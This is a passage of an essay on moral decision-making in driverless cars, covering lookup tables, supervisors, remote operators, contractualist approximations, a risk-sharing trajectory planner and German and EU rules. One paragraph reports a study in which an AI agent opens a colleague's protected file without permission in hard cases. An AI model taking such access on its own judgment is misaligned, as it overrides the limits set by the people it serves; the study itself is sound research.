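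The aircraft carries the results as a table. In flight, the system estimates its situation from sensor readings, looks up the nearest entries in the table, and picks the instruction with the lowest expected penalty. It repeats this about once a second, so the advice can change if the other aircraft does something unexpected.

A similar table would work for the Moral Machine's 26 million dilemmas. Each has only two possible outcomes, so the winners of a full vote would fit into just over 3 megabytes. At 2 ms per vote, the chip assumed earlier could calculate them all in under 15 hours. A car with this table would not need the summary model, and its choices would always match the full vote on these cases.

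Real emergencies have many more possibilities. Each new feature with ten possible values makes the table ten times larger, so adding six such features would increase it from 3 megabytes to 3 terabytes. ACAS X keeps its table small by describing a basic encounter with only a few numbers, including the difference in altitude, each aircraft's climb rate, and the time until they pass. Its moral problem is also easier, because everyone on both aircraft wants to avoid the collision. Its designers must decide how many false alarms are acceptable, but they don't usually have to decide which aircraft to save.

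### A supervisor that asks for a new plan

A car can also save computation by running a quick check on whether its current plan is acceptable and looking for another only if it is not. *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) tests this in a simulation of a car stuck behind a slow cyclist on a narrow road.

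At each time step, the supervisor calculates three scores between 0 and 1. The policymaker's score falls when the car enters the oncoming lane. The cyclist's score falls when the car comes within 8 metres, and falls further if the car stays that close for more than 5 seconds. The driver's score falls after the car has spent 10 seconds within 12 metres of the cyclist. If any score drops below 0.7, the supervisor triggers the planner to compute a new path, and the planner can temporarily reduce its penalty for breaking traffic rules.

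Without the supervisor, the car followed the cyclist all the way and reached its destination in 35 seconds. With it, the driver's score fell below 0.7 after 11.5 seconds, and the car crossed into the oncoming lane to overtake. It reached its destination in 18 seconds.

This was a single simulated scene, so it shows only that the mechanism can work and that the results depend heavily on the formulas. The driver's impatience triggered the overtaking, which temporarily lowered the scores of both the cyclist and the policymaker. Suryana and colleagues acknowledge that the supervisor detects a conflict between people's reasons without resolving it. A vote could help choose between the new paths. This decision would be much less urgent than one after a brake failure, since the car waited more than 11 seconds before it started looking for another path.

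### Asking a remote operator

Some driverless cars stop and contact a person in a control centre when their software cannot determine what to do. This works well for a car waiting at a construction site, but the answer may arrive too late for a moving car.

*LAVQA* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured this risk in CARLA with a simulated operator who decided whether the car should go ahead with a merge or turn. In the basic version, the operator judged the scene as if the answer would take effect immediately. In the improved version, the operator saw how the collision risk would change during the delay. The table shows the percentage of runs that ended in a collision, first for the basic version and then for the improved one.

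| Delay | Merging | Turning right | Turning left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 ms | 100% → 16% | 80.8% → 9% | 46% → 12% |
| 300 ms | 100% → 37% | 82.8% → 34% | 49% → 16.3% |
| 400 ms | 100% → 66% | 97.3% → 72.8% | 53.8% → 37.1% |

Showing the simulated operator the future risk reduced collisions up to ninefold when the delay was 200 ms, but by at most about a third when it was 400 ms. The scenes were designed to produce conflicts, so the collision rates do not apply to ordinary driving. The simulated operator was a formula that triggered braking if the apparent risk exceeded 30 percent. A real person would probably need longer than 400 ms to understand the scene, choose an answer and send it over a network. Remote operators could therefore help with moral choices only if the car could first reach a safe place to wait.

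### Approximating what everyone would agree to

The staged vote is meant to approximate the result of a full vote. A system could instead approximate an agreement. Contractualism is the view that people should act in ways that everyone affected would agree to under fair conditions. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI systems should use approximations of such agreements that take little computation, and spend more effort only when it is worthwhile.

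An AI system could arrange a real negotiation, simulate one, ask what would happen if everyone acted in the same way, or follow a rule that people had already agreed on. As one way to measure the quality of an agreement, Levine and colleagues multiply together everyone's gains compared with having no agreement. Gains of 3 and 3 give 9, while gains of 5 and 1 give only 5, so this measure favours an even split. The system then chooses the method with the highest expected value of

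(gain of person 1 × gain of person 2 × … × gain of person N) − cost of the method

Suppose a simple rule leads to an expected product of 4 with a penalty of 0.1, while a simulated negotiation leads to 6 with a penalty of 1. After subtracting the penalties, the negotiation is better, 5 to 3.9. If an emergency raises its penalty to 3, its net value falls to 3 and the rule becomes the better choice.

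Levine and colleagues tested part of this idea on four language models, using 240 invented cases. In one type of case, an AI agent had to decide whether to open a protected file belonging to a colleague it could not contact. Following the usual rule was right in the easy cases, but in the hard cases breaking it would benefit everyone, including the person it normally protects. Models that followed rules wrote short answers but did badly on the hard cases. Models that simulated a negotiation were right nearly every time but wrote the longest answers. When the prompt told a model to choose between the two methods first, its accuracy and answer length fell in between.

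This is good evidence that a prompt can make a language model put more effort into harder cases. It is weaker evidence that simulated negotiation finds the right answer, because the researchers defined the right answer as the one such a negotiation should reach. They also measured effort by the length of the output and set no deadline. A car might not have time for a language model even to choose between methods.

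The formula also works poorly for a brake failure. Compared with staying on course, swerving benefits the passengers and harms the pedestrian, so one gain is negative and no agreement benefits everyone. People might still agree on a rule beforehand, when nobody knows who will be a passenger and who a pedestrian. The car could then apply that rule immediately. Levine and colleagues would count such a rule as one of the approximations that take little computation.

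There is some evidence that people reason this way. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2023), in *Resource rational moral judgment*, found that people relied less on general rules and more on effortful reasoning as the stakes rose. The evidence for language models was mixed. In an emergency, the high stakes are a reason for a car to think harder, but the very limited time is a reason for it to follow a rule.

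The AI proposal grew out of a theory of human moral judgment that Levine, Chater, Tenenbaum and Cushman set out in *Resource-rational contractualism* (2024). Critics dispute how people choose a method and what the methods approximate. *The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism* (2026) argues that computing capacity alone does not determine which method people use. Lloyd, in *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism*, argues that the theory has trouble explaining judgments about animals and people not yet born. The same problem arises in driving, because a dog in the road cannot take part in even a simulated agreement unless someone represents it.

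In *What is Morality for?*, Lieder, Cheung and Maier compare contractualism with other accounts of what morality is for, including global consequentialism, which judges actions, rules and motives by their consequences. *Agreements and disagreements with resource-rational contractualism* responds to critics by revising the theory. Levine, Franklin and colleagues say a rival account of morality would not necessarily undermine the AI proposal, because researchers with a different moral ideal could also approximate it with little computation. For a car, that ideal could be a full vote, which the summary model would approximate.

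## Fixed principles for sharing risk, applied in every planning cycle

The voting systems described so far choose who gets hurt once an emergency arises. Critics argue that designers make the moral choice long before a crash, that clear-cut dilemmas are rare, and that a car already shares out risk whenever it picks a speed or a position in its lane. A car could instead apply a few fixed principles about risk every time it plans, whether or not anyone is in immediate danger.

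### Moral choices before and between emergencies

A human driver reacts to an emergency largely by instinct. Goodall (2016) points out in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* that a driverless car follows software "sometimes programmed years before the crash". So Premise 1 of the argument from lack of time holds for the car's movement, which must begin within a fraction of a second, but not for the moral standard behind it. Noothigattu and colleagues could accept much of this, since their voters also answer before any emergency.

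Goodall's larger complaint is that emergencies get all the attention. He describes a patent in which a car in the middle lane of a motorway, with a large truck on its left and a small car on its right, keeps further from the truck and closer to the small car to maximise overall safety. Nobody is about to crash, but over millions of miles truck drivers would have slightly fewer crashes than drivers of small cars, and nobody asked either group for consent. If the shift caused one extra crash for every hundred million small cars passed, a fleet that passed ten billion of them would cause a hundred extra crashes.

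This poses a problem for premise 2, which requires the car's choice to reflect everyone's preferences. People presumably have preferences about lane position too, but the voting system would never take them into account because it runs only in emergencies.

Goodall proposes to treat all such choices as risk management. Designers give each bad event a magnitude, and the car multiplies it by the event's probability to get a penalty. In an example from a Google patent, a truck blocks a car's view of the traffic lights, and the car could move into the left lane to see better. Being hit by an oncoming vehicle has a magnitude of 20,000 and a probability of 0.01 percent, for a penalty of 2. Hitting a pedestrian has a magnitude of 100,000 and a probability of 0.001 percent, for a penalty of 1. With the other risks included, the penalties add up to 8, so the car should move only if a better view is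 worth more than 8 on the same scale. The numbers are only illustrations, but somebody had to decide that hitting a pedestrian is five times as bad as being hit by an oncoming vehicle.

For *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), Suryana, Calvert and colleagues asked 18 specialists about a similarly ordinary case. A driverless car is taking its passenger to an important meeting and comes up behind a cyclist travelling at half its speed. The opposite lane is empty, but crossing the solid double lines to use it is forbidden. The interviews produced 13 categories of reasons that a car should consider when it plans a manoeuvre. The specialists consistently put safety first, but they were willing to bend a traffic rule when following it strictly would defeat something more important. Twelve of them were academics, so their answers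 are weak evidence of what the public would accept.

People who pass a driving test are trusted to handle situations the test did not cover. *From Driverless Dilemmas to More Practical Common-Sense Tests for Automated Vehicles* (De Freitas, Censi and colleagues, 2021) argues that cars probably should not be given the same trust, and examines how to test their common sense. According to Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *Driverless dilemmas*, De Freitas and colleagues want cars' driving to be safe, predictable, reasonable, uniform, comfortable and explainable. *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas*, on which De Freitas also worked, argues that the dilemmas are too contrived to inform engineering or policy.

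Davnall (2019) argues in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem* that even in a real dilemma, the car should brake in a straight line. On this view, braking straight is always less risky than swerving, because the car can know so little about what will happen and because tyres that are steering hard have less grip left for braking. This advice doesn't help a car whose brakes have failed, as in the Moral Machine.

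### Dilemmas as tests of a principle

*Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (Keeling, 2019) defends the use of dilemmas without assuming that cars will ever face them. No gas is ideal, but the ideal gas law still helps physicists understand real gases. Similarly, an invented dilemma can isolate one moral consideration that also matters in messier cases.

Suppose a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. If the car brakes, the motorcyclist will hit and kill the pedestrians. If it accelerates into the motorcyclist, he will die but the pedestrians will be unharmed. A car designed only to reduce harm would have to kill him. Keeling thinks that braking is permissible, and that the difference between doing harm and allowing it must therefore matter morally.

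Some philosophers object that reasoning about risks is fundamentally different from reasoning about outcomes that are certain. Keeling answers that a car deciding under risk still has to multiply each outcome's probability by its moral value. Uncertainty makes the probabilities hard to estimate, but dilemmas help to settle the moral values.

Keeling accepts that a car cannot run an algorithm that takes a dilemma as its input and returns the permitted actions, partly because the car would not know for certain how many people are involved. The voting system looks much like such an algorithm. His defence of dilemmas therefore supports using those in the Moral Machine to criticise a principle more than to steer a car.

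Goodall also uses a dilemma in this way, imagining a car that always maximises safety and must hit one of two motorcyclists. The car would choose the one wearing a helmet. Many people would find that unfair, so either the car should ignore helmets or maximising safety is too simple a goal.

### How a risk planner works

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, turned the ethics of risk into working software. At every time step, their planner does the following:

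1. It generates many possible paths and estimates the risk that each path imposes on each road user.
2. It sorts the paths into four levels of validity.
3. It calculates a cost for every path in the best level that contains any.
4. It selects the path with the lowest cost, follows it for one time step and starts again.

Planners for driverless cars commonly sample paths. *RACP* (2024), which describes another such planner, explains that the samples should cover a variety of manoeuvres, such as holding speed, accelerating, giving way, changing lanes and nudging sideways within a lane. Geisslinger and colleagues use Frenet coordinates, which record how far the car is along a reference line and how far to one side of it. The line is usually the centre of the road, and *Safe planning and control under uncertainty for self-driving* (2020) notes that the method therefore works on a road of any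 shape.

The planner defines risk as

R = p × H

Here p is the probability of a collision and H is the harm it would do, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (the greatest possible). To find p, the planner uses a neural network that predicts where each road user will go, as a normal distribution around the most likely route. It then calculates the chance at each moment that the car and that road user will be in the same place.

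Harm depends mainly on how abruptly a crash would change someone's velocity. For road users A and B with masses m and speeds v, who collide at an angle α, the change for A is

Δv = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2·v_A·v_B·cos α)

Suppose a 1,500-kilogram car travelling at 10 m/s hits a cyclist who is crossing its path at a right angle at 5 m/s and weighs 90 kilograms with the bicycle. The cyclist's velocity changes by 10.5 m/s and the car's by only 0.6 m/s. The planner converts this change into harm with an S-shaped formula:

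H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁·Δv − c_area))

The last constant depends on which part of the vehicle is hit. Geisslinger and colleagues fitted the constants to records of American crashes, so that H tracks the probability of a serious injury. They did this separately for people inside vehicles and for those without such protection.

The risk to each person varies along a path, and the planner uses the highest value. If a cyclist's risk is 0.01 at one moment, 0.03 at the next and 0.02 after that, the planner uses 0.03. Adding the three would count much of the same danger more than once.

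### The risk ceiling

The four levels, from best to worst, are valid paths, paths that exceed a maximum acceptable risk, paths that lead to a collision, and paths that the car physically cannot follow. The car may exceed the maximum risk only if it has no valid path. For instance, if overtaking a cyclist would be too dangerous, the car has to stay behind.

The car weighs comfort and travel time as well as risk while it has a valid path, and only risk when it has none. A car with failed brakes would therefore decide by the same procedure it uses on an empty road. It would not have to recognise that it was in a dilemma, as a system with a special emergency mode must.

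Goodall sees an advantage in risk management because it always recommends some action and never requires following a rule regardless of the consequences. He contrasts this with a car programmed to prioritize avoiding pedestrians and cyclists, then other vehicles, then objects. Such a car might accelerate for a 1 percent chance of missing another vehicle, even though braking would lead to a much less severe, low-speed crash.

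Someone still has to set the ceiling on risk. *Risk Management Core* (2023) notes that standards for acceptable risk take different forms, such as deaths per year, severe accidents per year or a positive balance of risk overall. Designers cannot convert a limit on deaths per year into a limit for one manoeuvre unless they know how often cars will attempt manoeuvres that dangerous.

The choice of path also depends on how risk is defined. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) compares paths by expected damage, worst possible damage and two measures that focus on unlucky outcomes. The ranking changed with the measure and with the level of risk considered acceptable, so no path was best in every case.

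### The cost of a path

Geisslinger and colleagues combine four principles in one formula:

J_risk = w_B·J_B + w_E·J_E + w_M·J_M − w_B·J_R

J_B stands for total risk, J_E for equality, J_M for the worst-off and J_R for responsibility. The weights w determine how much each principle counts. One preprint of the paper repeats J_B in place of J_R, which would cancel out total risk, but the version Geisslinger and colleagues posted in July 2022 has J_R.

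The planner measures total risk as the average risk of all the road users it has detected, and equality as the average difference in risk between each pair of them. Suppose a car is overtaking a cyclist while another car approaches. Path A passes close to the cyclist, while path B leaves the cyclist more room but moves closer to the oncoming car. The risks in this example are far higher than in normal driving.

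| | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger's risk | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Cyclist's risk | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Oncoming driver's risk | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Average risk | 0.043 | 0.047 |
| Average difference | 0.060 | 0.027 |
| Sum of both | 0.103 | 0.073 |

Path A has the lower average risk, so a planner that minimised only total risk would choose it. The differences in risk between people on path A are 0.08, 0.01 and 0.09, which average 0.060. A planner that gave equality more than a tenth of the weight of total risk would choose path B, and with equal weights path B scores much better.

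Valuing equality can also lead the planner to choose a path that is worse for some people and better for nobody. Suppose path C gives all three people a risk of 0.10. It is much worse than A for the passenger and the oncoming driver, and no better for the cyclist. But because its risks are equal, its cost is just their average, 0.100, which is slightly less than A's 0.103. If A and C were the only paths and their other cost terms were equal, the planner would choose C. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality. An average of voter models avoids the problem because it never overrules a unanimous preference. A designer could avoid it here by first discarding any path that is worse than another for someone and better for nobody.

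The term for the worst-off looks at harm without multiplying it by probability:

J_M = (largest possible harm)^γ

The exponent γ is at least 1 and keeps this term from dominating the others. Suppose the worst possible harm is 0.5 on one path and 0.3 on another. With γ = 1, the difference of 0.2 would outweigh any difference in average risk in the example. With γ = 5, the two values shrink to 0.031 and 0.002, so the other principles still matter.

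Finally, the planner discounts the risk of people who are responsible for the danger. Each road user i gets a number rᵢ that is at least 0 and less than 1. Someone who breaks a traffic rule gets a higher number, and so does a driver who runs into the vehicle ahead. People in motor vehicles always get a small number because the mass of their vehicles endangers others. In the example at the beginning, the risk to the athlete crossing against a red light would count for less than the risk to someone crossing on green. Geisslinger and colleagues recognise that the software cannot tell a careless pedestrian from one who is running for his life.

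The formula is meant to ensure that the car never gains by increasing a responsible person's risk, but as printed it does not guarantee this. J_R is the sum of rᵢ × Rᵢ, whereas J_B is the sum of the risks divided by the number of people. Suppose the cyclist in the example has a responsibility of 0.4. Raising the cyclist's risk by 0.01 adds 0.0033 to the average but subtracts 0.004 for responsibility, so these two terms together make the path look better. Dividing J_R by the number of people as well would correct this.

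Dilemmas of the kind Keeling defends are useful for checking such a planner. It would treat the two motorcyclists alike if their speeds and weights were the same, because its harm formula doesn't include helmets. When the third motorcyclist skids towards the crowd, the planner would probably brake, which Keeling thinks is permissible. It would do so because it counts only collisions with the car itself and ignores the deaths on the pavement, not because it distinguishes killing from letting die.

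### What the calculation costs

The computation these formulas require depends on the number of paths, the number of road users nearby and the number of moments the planner checks along each path, not on the size of the population.

Geisslinger and colleagues designed the harm formula to be fast, but they give no running times for the planner. As a rough estimate, a planner that compares 1,000 paths at 50 moments each, with 20 other people nearby, would calculate a million risk values. If each took 1,000 operations, the chip assumed earlier would need about a millisecond. The equality term would add 190,000 differences, which take almost no time. Predicting where the 20 people will go would take longer, but a driverless car has to do that anyway.

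Under the same assumptions, a Borda count among 1.3 million voter models would take about 13 seconds for 1,000 paths. The voting system avoids this delay by comparing only a short list of manoeuvres, while the risk planner is fast enough to compare every path in every cycle.

Generating the paths can also be fast. In *Motions in Microseconds via Vectorized Sampling-Based Planning*, Thomason, Kingston and Kavraki (2023) made sampling-based planners for complex robots more than 500 times faster by running many small calculations in parallel on ordinary hardware. This reduced planning times from at least hundreds of milliseconds to microseconds. Their planners search for collision-free movements and do not weigh one person's risk against another's, so the result suggests only that sampling would not be the bottleneck.

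### Results in 2,000 simulated scenarios

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner in 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a set of benchmarks for driving software. Some scenarios reproduce recorded traffic, and others were designed to be dangerous. The ethical planner gave every principle the same weight. They compared it with a selfish planner, which considered only the risk to the car itself, and a standard planner, which ignored risk.

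Most risks were close to zero with every planner, so the researchers compared the 100 highest risks for each group of road users. The car's own risk was about the same with the ethical planner as with the selfish one, but the risk to others was significantly lower, especially for pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users, though they still faced more risk than the people in the car.

In the simulated crashes, harm to other road users was similar under the ethical and selfish planners. The researchers attribute this partly to the small number of crashes and partly to errors in the risk model. The test is therefore better evidence that the ethical planner reduces the risks it calculates than that it prevents injuries.

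It also leaves out much of what makes real traffic difficult. The other road users followed fixed courses and did not react to the car, so the researchers switched off the responsibility term. The only uncertainty was where people would go, so the test could not show how the planner handles a misidentified pedestrian, as in Tempe. When the Technical University of Munich announced the planner's publication (TUM, 2023), the researchers had validated the planner only in simulation and planned to try it on a research vehicle.

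Wei and Wang (2023), in *Ethical Decision-making for Autonomous Driving based on LSTM Trajectory Prediction Network*, compared the original planner with their own version on 2,000 CommonRoad scenarios. They added a term for total risk to the cost function and changed the network that predicts people's movements. In the table, harm is the sum over all collisions, and the figures for other road users include vulnerable road users.

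| | Original planner | Wei and Wang's version |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios completed | 70.70% | 77.95% |
| Total harm | 22.35 | 18.16 |
| Harm to the car's occupants | 11.50 | 9.86 |
| Harm to other road users | 10.84 | 8.30 |
| Harm to vulnerable road users | 3.11 | 3.45 |

Wei and Wang's version reduced total harm by 19 percent but increased the harm to vulnerable road users by 11 percent. They suspect that the extra weight on total risk caused the increase. The cause is uncertain because they also changed the prediction network and there were few serious collisions. But one would expect this pattern when a planner gives more weight to total risk and relatively less to how it is shared.

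### Who sets the weights

Geisslinger and colleagues leave the weights and the ceiling open. They want a social consensus to determine them and plan to study users' preferences, but they also suggest that countries, cultures or even individuals might choose different settings.

Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor proposed leaving the choice to individuals through an "ethical knob", with which a car's occupant could set how much the car favours its own passengers over other people. This would allow for people's moral differences and make the occupant share responsibility for the outcome. But pedestrians could not choose the setting, although it would affect them at least as much.

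Gogoll and Müller have argued for a mandatory ethics setting, the same for every car, because individual choice could leave everyone worse off. Suppose that a selfish setting reduces an occupant's yearly risk of death by one in a million, whatever the others choose, but that if everyone chooses it, the other cars raise each person's risk by three in a million. Each occupant is safer choosing the selfish setting, but if they all do, everyone's risk rises by two in a million.

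In the simulation, the selfish planner hardly protected the car's occupants any better than the ethical one, which is some reason to think that the temptation to choose a selfish setting is small. If that held on real roads, people would give up little protection under a common setting. But car buyers might still pay for a selfish setting because they believed it protected them.

The public could also vote on the common setting. This would avoid most of the difficulties of voting on emergencies, because voters would have to settle only a few numbers and could take months to do it. A survey could ask people to choose between paths such as A and B in the table, since few could say directly how much equality should count compared with total risk. Anyone who prefers B would be giving equality more than a tenth of the weight of total risk, and further questions could narrow the range. *Goodness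 behind a wheel* describes a hybrid approach, favoured by some researchers, that combines the public's moral intuitions with the judgment of experts.

Keeling does not think a vote alone could settle the matter. He discusses the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich's view that, because people disagree about morality, society needs a compromise most people can accept. Keeling agrees that a solution needs broad acceptance, but denies that acceptance is enough. If people collectively chose an immoral principle, its immorality would still be a reason to reject it. His objection applies to premise 2 in general, including a vote on the weights.

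Regulators have to approve the result. Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909), the German Road Traffic Act, requires the manufacturer of a driverless car to assess its risks and prove to the authorities that critical parts are protected. The Federal Motor Transport Authority can then license the car. The Act's technical requirements set no numerical weights or risk ceiling, so a manufacturer still has considerable freedom.

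### Official limits on personal traits

Regulators have been more definite about which features a car may use. Germany's *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (BMVI, 2017) bans distinctions by personal features in unavoidable accidents. The same rule prohibits "offsetting" victims against one another, so a car may not sacrifice one person to save several others. However, general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable under this rule.

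The commission reconciles these positions by distinguishing choices made before anyone knows who will be in an accident from choices made once particular people are in danger. Beforehand, a program that lowers every road user's risk equally is in the interest of each of them, including those it later harms. The commission compares this to compulsory vaccination, which protects everyone although it injures a few people nobody could have identified beforehand. Once particular people are in danger, the car may not trade one person's life for another's. The members could not agree on what the car should do when several people are already in imminent danger and it can save only some of them.

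It is debatable whether the risk planner satisfies this standard. When it chooses path B over path A, it reduces the cyclist's risk by raising the passenger's, so it does not lower everyone's risk on that occasion. Someone who sometimes cycles and sometimes rides in a car might still be safer overall under such a policy, but a passenger who never cycles might not be.

In 2020 an expert group appointed by the European Commission took a position closer to the planner's. According to Geisslinger and colleagues, the group regarded dilemmas as a limiting case of risk management and asked that vulnerable road users get a similar level of protection to everyone else. This distinguishes people by how exposed they are in traffic, not by age or sex. In their interview study, Suryana and colleagues object that the group's advice on dilemmas assumes an unavoidable crash and does not fully cover routine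 driving.

German law now includes part of the ethics commission's rule. The Road Traffic Act, as amended in May 2026, requires a driverless car to have an accident-avoidance system that gives human life the highest priority. If the car cannot avoid endangering one life or another, the system may not weight those lives by personal characteristics. This clause does not cover the number of people at risk, so it leaves open whether a car may endanger one person instead of five.

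A voting system built on the Moral Machine data would need changes before it could operate in Germany. Its summary model would have to give the same weight to a girl, an elderly man and a doctor, whatever the respondents preferred. Voters could still influence how the car weighs larger groups against smaller ones, and perhaps passengers against pedestrians, but not how it chooses between people and animals, because the law already settles that.

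Geisslinger and colleagues left age, gender and quality of life out of their harm formula, partly to comply with such rules. This makes the formula less accurate. Goodall cites evidence that a 70-year-old is three times as likely to die as a 20-year-old, so a planner that ignores age probably underestimates the danger to older pedestrians. The German clause applies only when the car must endanger one life or another, so it does not obviously forbid a car from slowing down more for an elderly person at the kerb when doing so puts nobody else at risk.

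A planner can also treat groups unequally without using any personal trait. Goodall gives the example of a car that keeps a longer distance behind heavy vehicles because hitting them is more dangerous. More of its crashes would then involve small, cheap cars. If people with low incomes own most of those cars, they would bear more of the risk.
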